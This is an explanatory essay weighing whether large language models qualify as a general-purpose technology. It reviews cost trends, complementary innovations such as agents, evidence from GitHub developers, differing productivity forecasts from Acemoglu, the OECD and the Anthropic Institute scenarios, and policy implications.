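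*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. That 750-fold fall is unusually fast, since a steady 13-fold annual rate would give about 47-fold over 18 months.

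Cheaper chips can explain only a small part of the 13-fold rate. In an example from Baily and colleagues, a $349 graphics processor delivered 0.3 teraflops (trillions of calculations a second) in 2007, and a $299 one delivered 15.1 in 2024. The price of a teraflop fell from about $1,160 to $20, or by roughly a fifth each year, a 1.3-fold annual improvement. Most of the rest must come from better models and better ways of running them.

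When a benchmark answer gets cheaper, finished work does not get cheaper by the same factor, because an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps, may call a model hundreds of times to complete one job. Baily and colleagues regard the cost of running models as a binding constraint on the adoption of agents. Even so, improvement now has the strongest evidence of any criterion, and models have kept improving well beyond the generation that the 2023 raters had in mind.

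### Complementary innovation, from chat interfaces to agents

Baily and colleagues count ChatGPT as a complementary innovation. Before its launch in 2022, people mostly used OpenAI's models through code or an experimental website, and the chat interface made them available to everyone else. Under the 2023 rubric, however, a task that someone can do faster through ChatGPT is E1, so this example does not help confirm the E2 forecasts.

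Google's NotebookLM, from 2024, lets people upload documents and ask questions about them, which is close to the example in "GPTs are GPTs" of software that searches a company's own records. GitHub Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot put models inside programs that people already used to write code and documents. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code go further by taking on whole tasks for a programmer, reading and changing files and running tests by themselves. In health care, specialised agents make appointments and submit insurance claims.

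Some complementary technologies apply AI to physical work, most of which the raters labelled E0 (no exposure). Nvidia sells tools that connect AI models to robots, and newer models can turn camera images into instructions for a robot's joints.

Much of the software that raters had to imagine in 2023 therefore exists. But most of these examples come from companies that make AI models or sell the equipment to run them, whereas Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's loop requires innovation in the industries that use the technology. There is less evidence of innovation in those industries. Baily and colleagues report that 31% of job postings in the information sector mentioned AI and related skills in May 2026, up from 10% in 2021. By Goldfarb and colleagues' reasoning, these firms are hiring people to build on the technology, but the average share of such postings across all sectors was only 7%.

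Gallup's figures also suggest that few organisations have changed how they work. Only about one in ten employees at organisations that have adopted AI strongly agree that it has transformed how work gets done there. In Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, the most common uses among workers who use AI are writing and editing (51%) and search or research (49%). A chatbot is enough for much of this. Coding assistance and automation usually need more software around the model, and 16% of these workers use AI for each.

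Bresnahan (2024) had raised this problem for AI in general in *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?*, arguing that the early commercial uses were extremely profitable but narrow, and that AI needed further innovations to become general-purpose across the economy. The early uses succeeded where they did not require "digital transformation", roughly rebuilding a business around digital data and processes, but every path to wider use that Bresnahan examined does require it.

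LLMs have removed part of this doubt. A school or a law firm can start with a chat window, without rebuilding anything, which helps to explain why use has spread so far beyond technology companies. Deeper uses still seem to depend on the changes Bresnahan described. In case studies of information, health care, finance and electricity, two members of Baily's team found companies experimenting in all four sectors. They also found some disappointing projects and obstacles such as regulation, skill shortages and high costs.

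### Light bulb, dynamo and microscope

Calvino, Haerle and Liu (2025) reviewed the evidence for the OECD in *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, using theory, early empirical studies and some descriptive analysis of their own. They conclude that generative AI appears to show all three defining characteristics and has "considerable potential to qualify".

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, reach a similar verdict, but they also distinguish between three kinds of invention by how long each raises productivity growth:

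- **The light bulb** raises growth only while it spreads. If an invention makes every adopter 5% more productive and takes ten years to reach everyone, growth is about half a percentage point higher for those ten years and then returns to its old rate. Output per hour stays 5% higher.
- **The dynamo**, or electric generator, is a general-purpose technology, so continued improvement and co-invention bring new gains after the first ones have run out.
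- **The microscope** makes research itself more productive. It is an invention of a method of invention, as Cockburn and colleagues thought deep learning might be.

Baily and colleagues argue that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology, like the dynamo, and a tool that speeds up research, like the microscope. The second claim needs its own evidence, because a tool could be in every office and do little for research. Conversely, microscopes sped up discovery without entering most workplaces.

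To compare generative AI to the dynamo, the team relies on the kinds of evidence described above: surveys of use, new products built on the models, and falling costs. To compare it to the microscope, they list ways it could help researchers, such as repairing imperfect images, analysing large collections of text and replacing some experiments with simulations. They also expect it to help with drafting papers and grant applications, but leave open whether this saves time once someone has checked the draft.

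Their indicators of actual use in research are suggestive at best. An index of AI-related patents rose by 50%, but it reached that level in 2019, before ChatGPT, and it measures research on AI, not research done with AI. Since 2023, about 60 public companies a quarter have mentioned AI near words such as "research" or "discover", but this may partly reflect a wish to please investors. Scientists' heavy use of Claude is more relevant, though it doesn't show that they discover more.

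Mathematics now provides more direct evidence. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The result also settled two other central conjectures in the same field. AI can therefore produce important discoveries, at least where a computer can check the answer and no experiment is needed.

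In their 2025 abstract, Baily and colleagues "show" that generative AI has the characteristics of both kinds of invention. In the 2026 article they more cautiously report "suggestive evidence" that it is both, and they call it an open question whether firms will make the organisational changes that a true general-purpose technology needs.

### Whether the label is too broad or too early

Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, argued that calling AI a general-purpose technology was premature and probably incorrect in the long run. Their argument relied on the difference between having many uses and being widely used. In a survey covering 2017, only 2.8% of American firms were testing or using machine learning, and in 2019 AI jobs made up at most 2.4% of postings in any sector. They also noted that the neural networks of the time were mostly tied to a single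 task.

Later evidence rebuts much of Vannuccini and Prytkova's objection. One LLM can translate, write code and summarise contracts, and the share of firms using AI has grown far more than differences between the surveys could explain. The objection still holds for depth of use, because they meant use at scale in most economic activities, and 1.5 hours of use a week is some way short of that.

A second objection is that AI has close substitutes, because people or older software can usually do the same job. Requiring a general-purpose technology to have no close substitutes seems too strict, since steam was a close substitute for electricity until factories reorganised.

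Vannuccini and Prytkova proposed calling AI a "large technical system" instead, an infrastructure of interdependent parts like a telecommunications network. Its algorithms, chips and data improve together, and different users need different parts to improve. Carmakers want chips that use little power, for example, while hospitals want algorithms whose results can be explained. The recent falls in cost fit this description well, because they came from models and hardware together. But electricity also depended on generators, grids and motors, so a technology can be part of such a system and still be general-purpose.

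The objection is stronger against "AI" than against LLMs, which are easier to recognise as a single technology. But surveys that ask about AI in general overstate the evidence for the narrower claim about LLMs. In the Survey of Business Uncertainty, the figures are 78% for AI in general and 54% for LLMs.

A more basic doubt is whether anyone can identify a general-purpose technology except in retrospect. Vannuccini and Prytkova list carbon nanotubes, 3D printing and a technique for recombining DNA among the technologies that researchers have proposed as general-purpose, but few people would now rank these with electricity. Economists have already observed wide use and rapid improvement of LLMs, but they cannot yet tell whether the improvement will last for decades or whether most industries will reorganise around the technology.

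The slow reorganisation of production so far doesn't count against the claim that LLMs are a general-purpose technology. Baily and colleagues note that engineers had the foundations of solid-state computing by the end of the 1940s, and that the surge in productivity from information technology came some fifty years later. But a technology that would never transform production could also show little reorganisation after four years.

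## What the claim implies for diffusion, productivity and policy

If the gains from large language models come mainly through complementary innovation, most of them should arrive slowly. Eloundou and colleagues call co-invention costly and time-consuming, and write that the consequences of general-purpose technologies unfold over decades and are hard to anticipate. They did not predict how quickly firms would adopt LLMs, but in 2025 Rock told Benzell and Fradkin that the process would probably take a few decades.

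### Whether AI can speed up co-invention

Eloundou and colleagues suggested that LLMs, once good enough, would help to build the tools that make them useful. LLMs can write software, whereas an electric motor could not help to design the factory around it. This help would reduce the cost and expertise needed to build the tools and could speed up adoption. When Benzell raised the same point, Rock agreed but added that firms also have to change their business practices before they benefit from the tools.

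Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, in *Transformative AI and Firms*, consider a more extreme case, where AI surpasses people at most intellectual work and any firm can use it. (Aaron Chatterji was OpenAI's chief economist when the chapter appeared, though OpenAI did not support the work.) They describe a firm as a network of linked steps. Speeding up an early step may only lengthen the queue at a later one, so they expect gains more often near the end of a process. Building a better network also takes skilled people away from current production.

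Intangible capital of this kind usually takes many years to build. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that AI agents could shorten this process if they can build up their own knowledge of how to coordinate work. New firms could also design their operations around AI from the start and compete with older firms that have to reorganise.

How much time AI saves depends on which part of co-invention it speeds up. Suppose a hospital reorganising around LLMs needs four years to build software and six more to retrain staff, satisfy regulators and agree on who is responsible for errors. AI that builds software ten times faster would cut the total only from ten years to 6.4. To cut it much further, AI would also have to speed up the other six years of work. It could draft training materials and new procedures, but it cannot make regulators or cautious doctors trust them.

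### Evidence from software development

Programmers have used AI longer and more heavily than most workers, so software is a good place to look for these bottlenecks. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because developers who seemed not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately.

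Commits, or saved sets of code changes, rose by 40% with tools that complete code as a person types. The cumulative increase was 140% with agents that work alongside the developer and 180% with agents that work alone. But developers worked on only 50% more projects and issued only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that people can install.

The last comparison slightly exaggerates the loss. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, explains that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because these agents cannot release software directly. The 30% figure therefore covers only the first two kinds of tool, for which the increase in commits is 140%.

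Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to human work such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, shows how strong this limit is:

output = [½ × (code)⁻³ + ½ × (human work)⁻³]^(−1/3)

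The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If code and human work both start at 1, output is 1. Raising code to 2.8, an increase of 180%, raises output to only 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise output to just 1.26, unless people did more of the human work or AI took it over.

The researchers also found that the number of new apps in four large marketplaces had grown since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in the three months after release had not. The extra apps may be of poor quality, or people may need time to find them, and the data cannot separate these explanations.

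This evidence supports Rock's caution about tools that build tools. But the study leaves out software that companies build for their own use, which doesn't need to find customers in an app store, and much of the co-invention would take place there.

### Small effects so far

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper mostly completed in June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has so far had a small effect on aggregate productivity growth. They attribute the pickup in American productivity growth in recent years mainly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI, but they still think large and persistent effects from AI are likely.

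Executives report much the same about their own firms. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 89% reported no effect of AI on labour productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. Over the next three years, they expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% on average, and by 2.25% in the United States. They expect it to raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%, so about half of the expected productivity gain would come from employing fewer people.

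A J-curve would produce results like these. Firms are paying staff to learn the tools and rewrite procedures, but the executives' measure of productivity, sales per employee, leaves out the value of that work, as do the national accounts. Rock told Benzell and Fradkin that firms were still in the investment stage and far from seeing the returns. He thought official figures understated GDP only "very modestly", by about 1%, because they already include spending on data centres and chips fairly well.

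But the results would look the same if AI's true effect were small. Workers may be using chatbots mostly for minor tasks, and executives may be too optimistic about the next three years.

The J-curve formula also limits how much growth official statistics can be missing at present. If firms' uncounted investment in adapting to AI equals 1% of output, it would have to grow by 50% a year to hide half a percentage point of growth (1% × 50%), even with nothing subtracted for the existing stock of intangibles. If AI's benefits are much larger than this, most of them have yet to arrive, and improving the statistics would not reveal them.

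Data on individual firms could distinguish between the two explanations. If there is a J-curve, spending on training, process redesign and in-house software should be rising quickly now, and the firms that spend most should later become more productive than similar firms that only bought chatbot subscriptions. If the true effect is small, the heavy spenders will not gain this advantage, even several years after their spending levels off. National productivity is a weaker test because it changes for many other reasons. The exposure scores cannot settle the matter either. Benzell asked whether the gap between E1 and E2 shows how much intangible investment firms still have to make, and Rock said it does not.

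### Why forecasts from the same scores differ

Several economists have used the exposure scores to forecast productivity, with very different results. Many of them start from a formula that Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied to AI in 2024:

gain in total factor productivity = share of GDP in exposed tasks × share of those tasks that firms can profitably automate × average cost saving × labour's share of value added

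With Acemoglu's inputs, the productivity gain is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535, or 0.66% over ten years. The last term is included because AI saves on labour, which is only part of the cost of production. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares these inputs with those of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. It also includes three scenarios for 2030 from the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic. Korinek, Jones and colleagues published these scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* in September 2026.

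| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek: modest | Korinek: substantial | Korinek: extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving or gain on each | 27% | 40% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Total factor productivity gain | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |

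Aghion and Bunel's result is about ten times Acemoglu's. None of their inputs is more than three times as large as his, but the ratios multiply to a little over 10 (3.0 × 2.2 × 1.5 × 1.07).

*Miracle or Myth?*, by the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), also gives a higher estimate than Acemoglu's, with AI adding 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth rather than about 0.07. In a 2025 study of the G7 economies, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues multiply the gain on each task, the share of tasks exposed and the share of firms that adopt AI, using inputs that differ from Acemoglu's.

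- **Exposure.** Acemoglu uses a single figure of 20% of GDP. The OECD team has a baseline measure, for what the LLMs of 2023 could do, and an expanded one that adds software built on them. Only their slow scenario uses the baseline measure.
- **Adoption.** Acemoglu's 23% comes from a study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and coauthors. The OECD team projects that 30% to 60% of American firms will use AI in core business functions by 2034, following the paths of electricity, computers and the internet, or mobile phones.
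- **Gains.** The OECD team's average gain of 30% is close to Acemoglu's 27%. But the team treats it as a saving on all inputs, because workers who finish sooner also free up computers and office space. Acemoglu multiplies the saving by labour's share, which cuts it to about 14%.

Acemoglu's estimate of a 0.66% gain over ten years is sensitive to its inputs. Leaving out the labour share raises it to 1.2%. Also assuming 60% adoption raises it to 3.2%, and a 30% saving then brings it to 3.6%. If half of GDP were also exposed, an illustrative figure, the gain would be 9%.

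The OECD method probably overstates the gains, partly because it treats firms that use AI in core functions as using it for every exposed task, although most use so far is light. It also applies savings from experiments on single tasks to whole sectors, although Demirer and colleagues found that such savings shrink before they reach the final product. Acemoglu's inputs probably understate the gains, because they hold the technology close to its 2023 state.

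Researchers also disagree about what counts as exposed. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) classifies 42% of jobs as exposed, meaning that generative AI could automate at least half of their activities. The scores behind this figure, however, measure only whether a person could work faster, not whether AI could automate the work.

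### What the formula leaves out

All these calculations start with tasks that people already do. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes Acemoglu as saying that the estimates exclude gains from new tasks. He leaves them out partly because they are hard to measure, the exposure scores do not cover them, and the industry was not concentrating on them.

If LLMs are a general-purpose technology, the omitted gains could be larger than everything the formula includes. In 1900, a similar forecast for electricity would have counted the energy saved by replacing steam engines but left out the larger gains from redesigned factories. The OECD's expanded measure adds software for existing tasks but still leaves out new products and processes.

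However, the omission does not justify any particular higher forecast. New products may add a great deal or very little, and the exposure scores do not show which.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Because of this uncertainty, Korinek and colleagues present scenarios without assigning them probabilities. The scenarios assume that 20%, 30% or 50% of tasks are exposed, a range from the low end to near the high end of what the 2023 scores suggest is feasible. GDP in 2030 is then 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher, respectively, than it would be without AI. These gains are larger than the productivity gains in the table, mainly because higher returns also attract more capital.

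The extreme scenario requires a very fast change in how people work. The model starts in mid-2026 with AI able to affect 14% of tasks and doing 10% of the work in them, or 1.4% of all work. By 2030, AI's share of all work rises to 4% in the modest scenario, about a threefold increase in three and a half years, and to 30% (50% × 60%) in the extreme one, a more than twentyfold increase.

In every scenario, faster discovery raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, because physical work such as experiments still holds research back. Korinek and colleagues say this estimate is probably a lower bound, because their model omits some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up. It also omits rapid progress in robotics.

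Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* compares its modest scenario to the internet's effect on the economy. Economists often count the internet as a general-purpose technology, so even this scenario is compatible with the claim in "GPTs are GPTs". Classifying large language models as a general-purpose technology therefore does little to narrow the range of forecasts. Current data do not narrow it much either, because almost all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027.

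### Policy

Eloundou and colleagues call on governments to prepare for economic disruption. They warn that if LLMs are a general-purpose technology, their path may be hard for policymakers to predict and regulate. They recommend no specific measures, though they mention earlier work by David Autor and coauthors on education, training and the social safety net.

Speaking personally in the interview, Rock went further. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's externalities suggest a case for subsidising co-invention, but Rock, when asked about such subsidies, had seen no evidence of an externality that needed correcting. Rock did think central banks should track intangible investment, because an economy building a lot of it can look as if it is in recession when it is doing well. Rock opposed aggressive regulation and a six-month pause in development, and argued that reporting requirements fall hardest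 on start-ups and so protect large firms. Rock acknowledged having a personal interest in the matter.

The OECD's advice follows more directly from the idea that gains depend on diffusion. Filippucci and colleagues recommend investment in internet access and data centres, training in AI and other technical skills, and healthy competition. They also recommend retraining and well-functioning capital markets to help workers and capital move between industries, because uneven productivity growth can otherwise limit the overall benefit. The OECD's *Unlocking productivity with generative AI* (2025) adds critical thinking and problem solving to the recommended skills, because workers need them to judge when to use AI. Most of these measures would be useful even if LLMs turned out to be a more ordinary technology.

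The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a related case about national power in the 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Ding argues that a country benefits more from spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries than from inventing it or dominating the sector that makes it. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in much of the chemical industry, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine-based manufacturing more widely. Ding attributes this spread to American institutions that trained large numbers of ordinary engineers. For AI, this suggests that governments should give as much attention to technical colleges and smaller firms as to the leading laboratories.

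In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades because organisations and institutions change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They think this slow diffusion gives society time to learn from failures, so they favour resilience as an approach to safety, including stronger defences against cyberattacks and better monitoring of AI in use. They oppose confining powerful models to a few organisations, partly because this would concentrate power.

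These arguments depend on history being a good guide to the speed of change. Yotzov and colleagues note that as AI develops, even sophisticated extrapolation from the recent past can go badly wrong, and that some observers expect AI to transform work at an unprecedented speed. If so, forecasts based mainly on historical analogies deserve caution. Korinek and colleagues suggest that existing institutions need only small adjustments if AI's effects stay modest, but that governments may need new forms of insurance and income support in a more extreme scenario.

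The case for slow diffusion rests on how quickly organisations change, so faster progress in capability does not by itself refute it. The results from software development support that case. Faster progress becomes a stronger objection if AI takes over the review, planning and coordination that now slow firms down, because the historical delays came largely from people doing that work.

Slow diffusion also protects less against deliberate misuse than against economic disruption. In the interview, Rock worried most that someone might use AI to help make a dangerous virus. A person or small group could do this without waiting for firms to reorganise, so the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend may be needed long before the productivity gains arrive.
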